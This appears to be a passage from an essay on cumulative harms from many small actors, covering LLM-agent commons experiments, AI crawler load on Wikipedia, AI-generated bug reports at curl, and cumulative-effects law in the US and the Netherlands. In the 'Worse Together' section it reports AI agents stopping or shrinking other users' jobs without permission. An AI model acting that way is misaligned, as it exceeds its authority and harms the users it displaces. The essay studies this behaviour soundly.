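Real communities often make rules for shared resources and punish people who break them, which Hardin's herders never do. In a 1990 book, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew on many case studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems to propose eight principles that long-lasting arrangements had in common. The principles allow for many different local rules.

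Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 91 later studies. They also coded 77 individual cases by which principles were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully, leaving out whatever a case description didn't make clear. Three of the principles matter most here, and the review splits monitoring into two parts:

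| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership: everyone knows who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Someone monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions: penalties grow with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |

The differences are large, but published case studies aren't a random sample of the world's commons, and cause can run in the other direction. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests in which the guarded forests were in worse condition. The study's explanation was that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble.

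AI populations meet some of these conditions better than others. Clear membership is probably the hardest to meet, because anyone with an account can start another instance, whereas villagers know who fishes their waters.

Monitoring should be easier than at sea, because a computer can log every request. But the company that runs a service usually keeps those logs to itself, so the people whose agents share the service can't check what the others take. Graduated sanctions are also possible, since a service can slow down an account before suspending it. But an instance that ends with its task won't remember the penalty. To have a lasting effect, the penalty has to fall on the user or the developer.

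### The GovSim fishery

Ostrom's evidence concerns people, but Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, used a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models could also govern a commons. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the five agents in each run are separate instances of the same model.

In one version, the agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish die out. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

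Most of the 15 models never kept a resource going for the full 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of runs. Agents running on several of the weaker models used up everything in the first month and got 20 units each, when a year of restraint would have given them 120. Removing the discussions increased overuse by about 22% among the more successful models. Adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit lowered GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%.

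Piatti and colleagues also tried a moral question, "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. With this addition, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

The sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have had to work out. The improvement may therefore have come more from knowing the limit than from the moral question. Other results suggest that the agents needed help with the arithmetic. When models had to choose a catch in isolation, even the best picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also made the resource last much longer.

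### Newer models, same problem

Models newer than those of 2024 can still exhaust a commons. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in separate runs. Each agent had to maintain its own electricity supply. The agents couldn't communicate, but the researchers told them that the reserve was shared and that drawing it down heavily could reduce everyone's future supply.

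The reserve refills itself according to

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

where *S* is the energy it holds, *K* is its capacity and *r* is the speed of renewal. It refills fastest when half full. Together the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from it. When the reserve could replace at least that much, all three models preserved it. When it could replace at most 9.17, they emptied it, or very nearly, in 29 of 30 runs.

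The agents needed more energy than was renewed, but the shortfall was under half a kilowatt-hour per agent, less than 5% of what each used in a night. They could have closed it by cutting some flexible demand. More reasoning helped Gemini considerably but not the other two models.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what selfish agents would do if they planned ahead. Agents that valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's would have preserved the reserve. At 90%, they would have drained it about as badly as Grok did. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The agents may have been short-sighted, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate, and the experiment doesn't show which. The reserve also had only four users, so each bore about a quarter of the damage it caused. Foresight would give a selfish agent much less reason for restraint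 if it shared the reserve with a million others.

Agents that can make their own rules may not adopt the ones they need. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a version of GovSim could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws could fine agents for overfishing or expel a member. When the lake couldn't feed all five, the agents readily proposed laws that would remove someone and save the rest, but they almost never passed them.

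### Larger groups and selfish assistants

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. Running that many language models for every decision would be expensive, so they had each model write strategies in advance and turn them into code. Half the strategies followed an instruction to be selfish, and the other half followed an instruction to serve the group.

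In one public goods game, players get back less from their own contributions as the group grows. Each player either keeps one unit of money or contributes it to a pool, which is doubled and divided equally among everyone. A contributor gets back half of the unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, although the group as a whole gains just as much from each contribution.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total earnings were low. Hardin similarly argued that if people who respond to appeals to conscience have fewer children, conscience becomes rarer with each generation. A developer who trains an assistant to show restraint could likewise lose users to a less restrained one, and users can switch products much faster than generations pass.

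The simulated users cared only about payoffs, and the games had no fines or enforceable agreements. Willis and colleagues present the result as showing which way competition pushes users, but they don't predict how quickly real users would move that way.

### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports the most realistic experiments so far. It tested up to five frontier models in 77 scenarios, each with several users who wanted different things from one resource. In some runs a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In others each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other in only some of these runs.

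Separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four environments. In the first, researchers shared a budget of tokens for running jobs overnight. In the second, programmers shared the machines that test software changes before a release. In the third, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the fourth, groups of friends or travellers placed joint orders and bookings.

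These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The third gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the patient they displaced losing out:

| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents with the best remedy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
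| Software testing | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

The agents sharing the token budget achieved only 7% without messages. But communication didn't always help. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, four of the five models did at least as well without messages. In the group orders, one user's agent often placed the order before reading a message with another user's request. The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often.

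Much of this was wasted capacity, like the road that commuters left nearly empty, rather than the overuse in Hardin's tragedy. As the groups sharing the token budget grew from four users to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents also spent tokens on jobs they never finished.

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it, but the higher total did not help the users whose jobs were stopped.

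A coordinator sees every request and works for every user, so its advantage could come from better information or from the lack of competing interests. The remedies are better evidence of the cause, because each user kept a separate agent. For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own. For software testing, they told the agents which changes mattered most to the release manager, and Opus 5 then did about as well without a leader as with one. At the clinic, they told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere and to act on information that came through another caller.

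These results suggest that much of the loss came from missing priorities and poor procedures, both of which developers can correct. Incentives may still have mattered, since an instruction to follow a common order of priority also tells some agents to give way. Each remedy also needed someone who knew about the whole group and could instruct all its agents. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces may have no such person, particularly when a group forms only because many people have started using the same resource.

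## Cumulative effects already measured outside the laboratory

Wikipedia is a shared resource that anyone can read without an account, and the companies that send programs to copy its pages mostly can't see what the others are taking. Its operators have published figures on the resulting load, as has curl, a volunteer software project that receives large numbers of AI-written bug reports. Both have also had trouble with individual abusers. A limit on each user can stop those abusers, but the harm caused by large numbers of users is harder to deal with.

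### Crawlers at Wikipedia

Serving one web page usually costs almost nothing. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, stores recently requested pages in data centres close to its readers, so when a famous person dies, huge numbers of people can read the same stored copy of the page about them. A crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, also requests obscure pages that nobody nearby has read lately. Those requests go to a core data centre, which makes them much more expensive to serve.

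Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that bots made about 35% of page views but caused at least 65% of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. On those figures, bots caused at least 3.4 times as much of this traffic per page view as people did. The bandwidth used to download images and videos had also grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because bots were collecting material to train AI models.

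This growth uses up the spare capacity that Wikipedia needs for sudden surges. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of one of his presidential debates, and network traffic doubled. A few of the foundation's internet connections were full for about an hour, and some readers had to wait for pages to load. Suppose a connection can carry 100 units and ordinary traffic takes up 40. A news event that adds 40 causes no trouble. If crawlers raise ordinary traffic to 60, the same event fills the connection, and readers that day may have to wait for pages to load.

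In March 2026, *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) described the load as still unsustainable and said that about a third of the requests to Wikimedia's APIs (the channels through which programs ask for data) came from unidentified senders. Smaller sites can handle less traffic. Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* describes a research database that was receiving about a million requests a day by the end of September 2025. That is fewer than 12 a second, but it was enough to cause timeouts and repeated reboots on a modest server.

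Wikimedia sets limits for each client. Its policy in April 2025 was that anyone downloading media files should stay below 25 megabits a second. Four thousand clients could obey that rule and still take 100 gigabits a second between them. Petrillo and Müller note in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that several teams in one large company may each download the same data, and that big companies don't always know how much traffic they generate.

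Wikimedia may share some of the blame. A commenter on the article by Mueller and colleagues pointed out that the foundation had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so even a considerate developer who wanted them all had to crawl the site. Mueller replied that crawlers also fetch material that is available in bulk, because their operators prefer a tool that works on every website. Both points seem right. Offering a bulk download might still help, and it wouldn't require counting crawlers.

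Human page views on Wikipedia also fell by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, according to a Wikimedia employee's estimate quoted by FlowingData (2025). The Wikimedia Foundation attributes the fall to generative AI and social media. When millions of AI answers each save someone a visit, they reduce the number of people who might go on to edit an article or donate. A limit on crawling can't prevent this, since an AI model can answer from its training data without sending Wikipedia any request.

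### An outage with one main culprit

On 7 May 2026, scrapers (programs that extract data from websites) overloaded the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search Wikipedia's companion database of facts. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), half of all outside requests timed out at the worst point, and the outage lasted almost four days. The overloaded database also rejected updates from Wikimedia's own software, so six servers returned facts more than 20 hours old.

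The engineers' account is in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), a page on the foundation's public bug tracker. The engineers first limited the scrapers visible in a sample of one in every 128 requests, but the outage continued all weekend. On Monday they searched the service's own logs, found a scraper that the sample had missed and limited it too. Timeouts then returned to their usual level.

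By the end, the disruption depended on one client, and limiting that client worked. Crossref's *Degraded performance on Public and Polite REST API* (2026) describes a similar disruption in June at Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, where a single user kept finding ways around the rate limits. Crossref didn't say that the user was running AI. Neither incident is good evidence that small, compliant users can together cause a disaster.

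In October, the Wikimedia Foundation said that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries on its sites, and that this might have contributed to the May outage (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity (Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, 2026). Nobody has established that these agents were the scraper the engineers missed. If they were, what looked to Wikimedia like one abusive client could have been many instances, each with its own task and a modest number of queries.

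Limits on clients also block people who aren't causing the problem. Novaknown reports that when scrapers took the query service down in January 2026, an engineer's hasty block shut out a user whose program made two requests an hour.

### Bug reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Anyone who thinks they have found a security flaw in it can report it to a small team of maintainers, who then have to find out whether the flaw is real. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described a team of seven and an assessment that takes anything from hours to several days, usually with several people involved. Daniel Stenberg leads the project.

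At first, the problem was carelessness. curl paid rewards for genuine flaws, and during 2025 people sent in AI-written reports about functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. According to the news site LWN, Stenberg added a form asking reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting to it. He also banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards.

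Since the spring, the invented reports have practically disappeared, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. The number of reports went up anyway:

| Period | Reports received | Work, at four hours per report |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 3–4 a week | 12–16 hours a week |
| May 2026 | more than 1 a day | more than 28 hours a week |
| About a week in October 2026 | about 10 a day | 280 hours a week |

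The May figure comes from a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes, and the October figure from Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026). The four hours are a fairly low assumption, but the October rate would still fill a 40-hour week for all seven people on the 2025 team. In the May post, Stenberg also wrote that, for the first time in his life, his wife had begun to worry about his working hours.

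The situation in 2026 is much closer to the reservoir. A typical sender has found a real problem and reports it properly, which the project used to pay people to do. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that the maintainers can't just discard AI-assisted reports, because they are usually accurate and ignoring a vulnerability leaves users exposed. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) add that good reports take longer to assess than bad ones.

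The slides also list duplicates as a problem, because more than one person runs the same tools. If 50 people run the same scanner on curl and all report the same 10 findings, the maintainers receive 500 reports about 10 flaws. Only the first report of each flaw is useful, but senders can't know whether theirs is the first. Here the similarity between copies of a model directly increases the amount of wasted work.

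In November, curl received a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service that it had asked to join. Stenberg (2026) notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service itself rated 44 of them as low severity. He adds that other people would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. A limit of one finding per sender would have blocked the email but allowed the same 45 findings from 45 different people, who might also have sent duplicates.

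The project has tried two remedies. It now allows each contributor only two open pull requests (proposed changes to the code) at a time, whether or not they use AI. This encourages people to finish one change properly before starting the next, but a hundred new contributors could still have 200 open at once. To manage the total workload, the project has also required people to report minor vulnerabilities in public since 26 October 2026, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so the maintainers can now share most of the work. However, attackers can read about those flaws before there is a fix.

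Some of the effect is beneficial, because each flaw the maintainers fix makes billions of installations a little safer. A limit strict enough to give them a rest would also leave more flaws unreported. But running a scanner takes little effort, while checking its findings takes a lot, and the people who do the checking can't charge anyone for that work.

### More papers on fewer topics

Cumulative effects are less obvious in research and writing. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the research done with AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics and led to 22% less engagement among scientists. It also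 tended to move towards areas that already had plenty of data.

One scientist's choice to work in a data-rich field does no harm and may do some good, since the resulting paper may be excellent. The choice would not breach a per-agent limit, because the range of topics is a property of the whole set of papers. If anyone is harmed, it is the people who would have benefited from work on neglected questions, and they are hard to identify.

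The study can't fully separate the effect of AI from the kind of scientist who adopts it, and ambitious researchers in crowded fields may have adopted it sooner. Much of the AI it covers also predates language models. A narrowing of under 5% is modest, and faster progress could be worth it.

An experiment with fiction gives clearer evidence of cause, on a much smaller scale. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had about 300 people write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to one another. A reader who saw only one story could not have noticed the similarity. The result fits the finding by Ballestero and colleagues that copies of a model often name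 the same city when people would name different ones.

### The case that little has happened yet

Some researchers think harms from the combined behaviour of AI agents are still mostly in the future. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026, such as programs that let an agent send email or control a browser. Stein describes the "structural risks" of agents replacing people on a large scale as "mostly theoretical" and says they haven't yet materialised. Examples include agents flooding emergency phone lines or withdrawing money from a bank all at once.

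Nothing at Wikipedia or curl comes close to that. The crawlers visiting Wikimedia's sites are also largely outside Stein's subject, since many are simple programs that only gather training data. So the 2025 crawler figures and Stein's assessment can both be right.

But the assessment comes from the paper's background discussion, not its survey. Stein counted tools and downloads, which don't measure whether a server failed or a maintainer gave up. The data also end before the May outage and the worst of the flood at curl. The survey does show that agents are becoming better equipped to cause such problems. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, so it isn't surprising that a software project was among the first to be overwhelmed.

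Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that slow harms get too little attention because they are hard to see, a claim they call the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. They think safety work that concentrates on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents will underestimate any harm that depends on a long history of use. Their main example is someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be kind and reasonable, but months of them make other explanations harder to consider.

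This effect accumulates over time in one person's life, whereas at the reservoir the copies all act at once. Testers face a similar difficulty in both cases, because checking one answer can't settle either question. Li and colleagues give three reasons why the gradual kind is especially hard to study. It leaves no single event to inspect. It is also hard to attribute, since a person who becomes isolated while using an assistant may have turned to it because they were already lonely. And researchers have to decide what to measure, over what period and against what baseline, whereas Wikimedia and curl could at least count what arrived.

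Li and colleagues present social media as a guide to what researchers should investigate, and they warn against assuming that repeated AI use is harmful. Repetition can also help someone learn, and they cite studies in which people felt less lonely after using an AI companion. They argue that to establish harm, researchers have to name a specific bad outcome and test whether AI use contributes to it.

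## Environmental law: assessing effects together and exempting small ones

In a cumulative effects assessment, environmental regulators pick a resource that might be harmed, such as a wetland or a fish population, and look for everything that contributes to the harm. They then compare the combined effect of many projects with what the resource can withstand. They also exempt small projects, such as new barns, because studying every one would take more effort than it is worth. The exemption is safe only if the exempt projects are harmless together, and in 2019 a Dutch court found that the government hadn't shown this for nitrogen pollution.

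### Adding up the damage to a wetland

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before going ahead with them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, issued regulations for these studies. The regulations defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carries them out. Under this definition, cumulative impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

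The Council's 1997 handbook, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, divides the assessment into 11 steps. Assessors choose the resource, set the area and period to study, and list the other actions that affect the resource. They then work out how much stress it can withstand, describe its baseline condition and estimate the combined effect. If the effect is too large, they look for changes to the project that would reduce it. Finally, they monitor what happens.

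Suppose a wetland originally covered 1,000 hectares, and ecologists think its birds will stop breeding if it loses more than 300. Someone applies to fill in 2 hectares, or 0.2% of the original area, for a car park. The assessor finds that a hundred earlier projects filled in 200 hectares and that 30 planned ones will fill in another 60. With the car park, the total loss comes to 262 hectares. Another 19 projects of the same size would bring it to 300, and a twentieth would take it past that.

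The bounds an assessor chooses can change the result. If the assessor compares the car park with all the wetlands in the state, 2 hectares will seem negligible. If the assessor starts from today's 800 hectares and ignores the earlier loss, the count of lost wetland restarts at zero with every application. An inaction baseline similarly leaves other agents' effects out of an AI's impact penalty, whereas the 1978 definition includes them.

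NEPA requires an agency to consider and describe the effects, but the agency may still approve the twentieth project. Even a perfect assessment only provides information, which somebody still has to act on.

### What remains of the US rules

The Supreme Court narrowed the duty to assess effects in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a proposed railway connecting oil fields in Utah with refineries on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court had faulted the federal railway board for not analysing the effects of burning the oil or of the extra drilling the line would encourage. The Supreme Court held that NEPA doesn't require an agency to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on such questions. Five justices joined this reasoning, and three others reached the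 same result on narrower grounds.

The majority argued that an agency isn't legally responsible for an effect it has no power to prevent, even if the effect is foreseeable. The railway board doesn't regulate oil wells, so it could do little with a study of them. The Court also thought fear of lawsuits had led agencies to write ever longer reports and spend more time on them.

Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, objects that the ruling replaces the old test of whether an agency could foresee an effect with a test of whether the agency regulates the activity that causes it. Paterson argues that this change undermines cumulative assessment, although the Court never acknowledged doing so. Agencies may still consider wider effects, but courts can no longer require them to.

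The railway case was about projects that the line would lead to. The projects at the wetland don't cause one another, and their effects add up, so the ruling may not settle how agencies should treat them. But Paterson's worry applies to them too. If ten agencies each license a tenth of the building around the wetland and assess only what they license, each will count about 26 of the 262 lost hectares. The Court's reasoning makes sense for any one agency, since none controls the other nine, but if all ten follow it, no agency has to work out the total.

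The 1978 definition is also no longer in force. The Council repealed it in 2020, restored it in 2022 and removed it again in 2025, along with all its other NEPA regulations. The removal became final on 8 January 2026. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the Council's authority to bind other agencies had come from a 1977 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NEPA remains in force, and agencies now follow their own procedures. In guidance from February 2025, the Council reminded them that the words "cumulative effects" don't appear in the act.

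At the same time, exempting small projects has become easier. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program reports that in April 2025 the Council encouraged agencies to set a dollar threshold below which projects need no review. In April 2026 it issued new guidance on categorical exclusions, which exempt types of action that normally have no significant effect. An agency can now justify an exclusion by citing its past analyses. The earlier guidance also required it to monitor finished projects to check the predictions in those analyses. The change matters most for very common types of project. A thousand reports that each found one project harmless are weak evidence that the projects were harmless together, and monitoring was the step most likely to reveal any combined harm.

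### A stricter test in Europe

The European Union's Habitats Directive protects a network of nature reserves called Natura 2000. Its Article 6(3) applies to any plan or project likely to have a significant effect on a site, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects". An authority first checks whether it can rule out such an effect. If it can't, the project needs a full study, called an appropriate assessment, and the authority may approve the project only once it is sure that the site will not suffer. A project that has no alternative may still go ahead if it is of overriding public interest, but the country must then compensate for the damage.

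This rule is much stronger than NEPA's because the joint test is part of the decision itself and doubt counts against the project. Under it, an authority would have to refuse the twentieth application at the wetland unless the exception applied.

The rule is hard to comply with where a site is already overloaded. Nitrogen from manure, traffic and industry settles on the land and acts as a fertiliser, so a few vigorous plants crowd out species that need poor soil. A habitat's critical load is the yearly nitrogen deposit above which its quality is at risk. *The Nitrogen Approach Program/PAS*, a presentation by Uylenburg, one of the judges in the later Dutch case, describes the country's nitrogen emissions as the highest in Europe, at about four times the EU average. Deposits exceeded the critical load in 118 of the country's roughly 160 Natura 2000 sites. Almost any new barn near one of these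 sites would add to a total that was already too high.

### The Dutch allowance

In July 2015 the Netherlands tried to solve this with a single national programme, the Programma Aanpak Stikstof. The government set an allowance of extra nitrogen for each site over six years and had one appropriate assessment made of the total. Individual farms could then rely on that assessment instead of getting their own. The allowance came largely from an expected fall in pollution, as stables became cleaner and farmers spread manure in better ways. Half of that fall would benefit nature, and the other half would make room for new activity.

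The programme measured deposits in mol per hectare per year. One mol of nitrogen weighs 14 grams, so a deposit of 1 mol puts about a milligram and a half on each square metre. The rules appear in the ruling that later ended the programme, the Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019). (The Raad van State, or Council of State, has one division that acts as a high administrative court and another that advises the government.)

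| Deposit on a protected hectare, per year | What the programme required |
|---|---|
| up to 0.05 mol | nothing |
| 0.05 to 1 mol | no permit, but farms and factories, among others, had to notify the authorities |
| more than 1 mol | a permit, with a share of the allowance for any increase |

The exemption threshold of 1 mol was low. The most sensitive habitats have a critical load of around 6 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, or 430 mol, so an exempt farm could add at most about 0.2% of it. Germany's highest administrative court has treated additions of up to 3% as insignificant where the existing load is very high. But together, 430 exempt farms could in principle use up the entire critical load of a hectare.

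The designers knew about this danger and included two safeguards. The first prevented a farm from splitting a large expansion into small ones by counting all its projects during the programme together. A farmer who planned three extensions of 0.9 mol each would need a permit for the second.

The second safeguard lowered the threshold as the allowance ran out. The government had reserved part of each site's allowance for exempt activities, and AERIUS, the software that calculated deposits, tracked how much of that reserve was left. If 5% or less remained on any hectare of sensitive habitat, the threshold for the whole site dropped from 1 mol to 0.05 mol. At first the threshold could return to 1 mol when more room became available, but under the rules in force from 2017 it stayed at 0.05 mol once the reserve had run down to 5%.

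Suppose the reserve on the busiest hectare is 20 mol. Nineteen farms that add 1 mol each use up 95% of it, which lowers the threshold to 0.05 mol. The last mol is enough for 20 more activities of that size. The rule had no further step to stop the twenty-first, and officials might not have known about it, because activities that small didn't have to notify anyone. The programme's annual monitoring could have picked up the excess later. The safeguard therefore made the per-project limit 20 times stricter at the right moment, but it didn't limit the number of projects.

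Before the EU's top court ruled in *Coöperatie Mobilisation for the Environment UA and Others*, Advocate General Juliane Kokott gave it an independent opinion (Kokott, 2018). She wrote that the automatic reduction countered the risk of "death by a thousand cuts". She thought it conceivable that science could justify thresholds this low, but left it to the Dutch court to check whether anyone had proved that they were justified.

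### What the courts decided

The case began when an environmental group challenged permits for six livestock farms near two peat bogs in the south of the country. The authorities had granted the permits based on the national assessment, without studying each farm. The Raad van State asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether this was lawful, and the court answered in November 2018 in *Coöperatie Mobilisation for the Environment e.a* (2018).

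The court accepted joint assessment in principle. It agreed that a general study is better suited to examining the cumulative effects of many projects than a series of separate studies. But the joint study, like a study of one project, must leave no reasonable scientific doubt that the sites will be unharmed.

The court treated exemption thresholds the same way. A country may allow small deposits without a permit if it has assessed all of them together beforehand and the assessment meets that standard. The national court must check in particular that deposits below the threshold carry no risk of significant damage. To justify an exemption, the government therefore has to show that the combined deposits are safe, even if each one is small.

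One of the main difficulties arose in a related case about grazing and manure spreading. Two provinces had exempted these activities because on average they would not increase nitrogen deposits. The court said that an average can't guarantee the safety of every site. If deposits fall by 10 mol at one bog and rise by 10 mol at another, the average stays the same but the second bog is worse off. The effect on a site depends on how intensive the farming is, how close it is and what other sources of nitrogen affect the site.

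The other point was that an assessment may not count the benefits of future measures unless those benefits are certain when it is made. Suppose a hectare with a critical load of 430 mol receives 450, and the government expects cleaner stables to cut this by 20. It therefore allows new farms to add 10. If the stables improve as planned, the deposit will fall to 440. If they don't, the new farms will already be there and the deposit will rise to 460.

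The programme's measures were supposed to cut ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotonnes a year by 2020, but the planners counted only 6.4 to allow for uncertainty. On 29 May 2019 the Raad van State nevertheless ruled that the assessment had relied on uncertain benefits. Some measures had not yet taken effect, and nobody could say with enough confidence which areas they would help. The authorities could also allocate room for new pollution before existing pollution had fallen. The court annulled the six permits and declared the exemption thresholds invalid.

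The court rejected the programme because the assessment behind the total was unsound. It didn't hold that a shared allowance or an exemption is always unlawful, but it said that a programme combining slow restoration with immediate new activity is hard to reconcile with the directive. A government that waited for deposits to fall before allocating the room this created would have had a much better case. But it would have had far less room to allocate, at least in the early years, and making room for new activity was one of the programme's two aims.

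### The farmers who had relied on the exemption

The ruling was hardest on people who had followed the rules. Because the thresholds were invalid, they had no legal effect from the start. Activities that had begun without a permit under the exemption therefore needed one, even if the farmer had properly notified the authorities.

Farmers with larger deposits were often better off. Any permit they had obtained remained valid if the time for appeals had passed. A notification gave no such protection, because confirming its receipt isn't a formal decision. A farm that added 2 mol could therefore be legal while its neighbour was illegal, even though the neighbour added only 0.9 mol and had notified the authorities as the government asked.

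Two weeks later, the agriculture minister wrote to parliament that the ruling had immediate and heavy consequences for individual businesses and also affected plans for flood protection, roads, housing and climate policy (Ministerie van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit, *Voortgang Natura 2000*, 2019). *Atmospheric Ammonia and the Natura 2000 Network* (UCC Environmental Law Clinic, 2024) reports that farm projects went back to the older, stricter system, in which any project that adds nitrogen to a site needs its own appropriate assessment.

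In March 2025, nearly six years after the ruling, advisers at the Raad van State were commenting on a bill to legalise projects from the programme (Raad van State, 2025). New permits still depend on finding room for the nitrogen, and many sites remain overloaded. In January 2025 a court in The Hague ordered the state to bring half of the nitrogen-sensitive land below its critical load by the end of 2030.

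Those farmers could not have protected themselves by being more careful. Each farmer's exemption depended on a calculation of everyone's combined effect, which none of them had made or could easily check. When the calculation failed, they all lost their legal cover on the same day. An exemption based on a total can therefore create a shared risk, even among people whose individual effects are tiny.

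### Should the calculation start at 1 mol?

Since the thresholds were struck down, the dispute has shifted to AERIUS, the software that calculates each project's nitrogen deposits. In May 2025 it treated deposits below 0.005 mol per hectare per year (70 milligrams of nitrogen) as zero. The Dutch government wanted to raise this calculation floor to 1 mol, which is 200 times as high and equal to the threshold struck down in 2019.

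The case for the higher floor comes from an expert opinion by Arthur Petersen, who argues that instruments can't reliably measure a deposit below about 1 mol, and that no one can trace the nitrogen on a particular hectare to a particular source. On this view, 0.005 mol is false precision, and a farmer shouldn't be held responsible for a figure that no measurement could confirm. The research organisation TNO agreed in a 2024 study at least that the limits of the instruments hinder checks of small calculated deposits.

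The proposal is legally appealing because it sets a floor instead of an exemption threshold. An exemption threshold is a policy choice, so the government has to assess the total of everything it exempts. Supporters present the floor as a fact about atmospheric science. If deposits below 1 mol can't be attributed to any source, the government isn't exempting anything and has no total to assess.

In its advice of May 2025, the Raad van State was not convinced. It left the scientific dispute to scientists, but said that a deposit too small to measure can still exist and that a model can still give a reasonable estimate of it. It regarded AERIUS as the best model available, including for individual projects, and noted that the directive requires authorities to consider the cumulative effects of different projects. It thought the higher floor was far from certain to survive in court, and would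 be defensible only after the government had put a credible and effective nature restoration programme in place.

The strongest argument for the low floor came in 2020 from the Hordijk committee, a government advisory body. It acknowledged that the uncertainty in the calculations was much larger than 0.005 mol, but still recommended keeping the figure because many small emissions could otherwise add up to a large increase.

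The earlier formulas for random errors explain why this is consistent. Suppose 1,000 sources each add 0.5 mol to a hectare, and the estimate for each one has a typical error of 0.5 mol. Each estimate is unreliable on its own, but if the errors are independent, the estimated total of 500 mol has a typical error of only about 16 mol, or 3%. That total is more than the whole critical load of the most sensitive habitats, yet a floor of 1 mol per source would record it as zero.

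Petersen's side can fairly reply that the estimates may share a bias. For example, every estimate could be a fifth too high. Researchers can look for such a bias by comparing the model's totals with measurements in the field, where the amounts are large enough to detect, and correct the model if they find one. Setting every small deposit to zero would certainly make the total too low.

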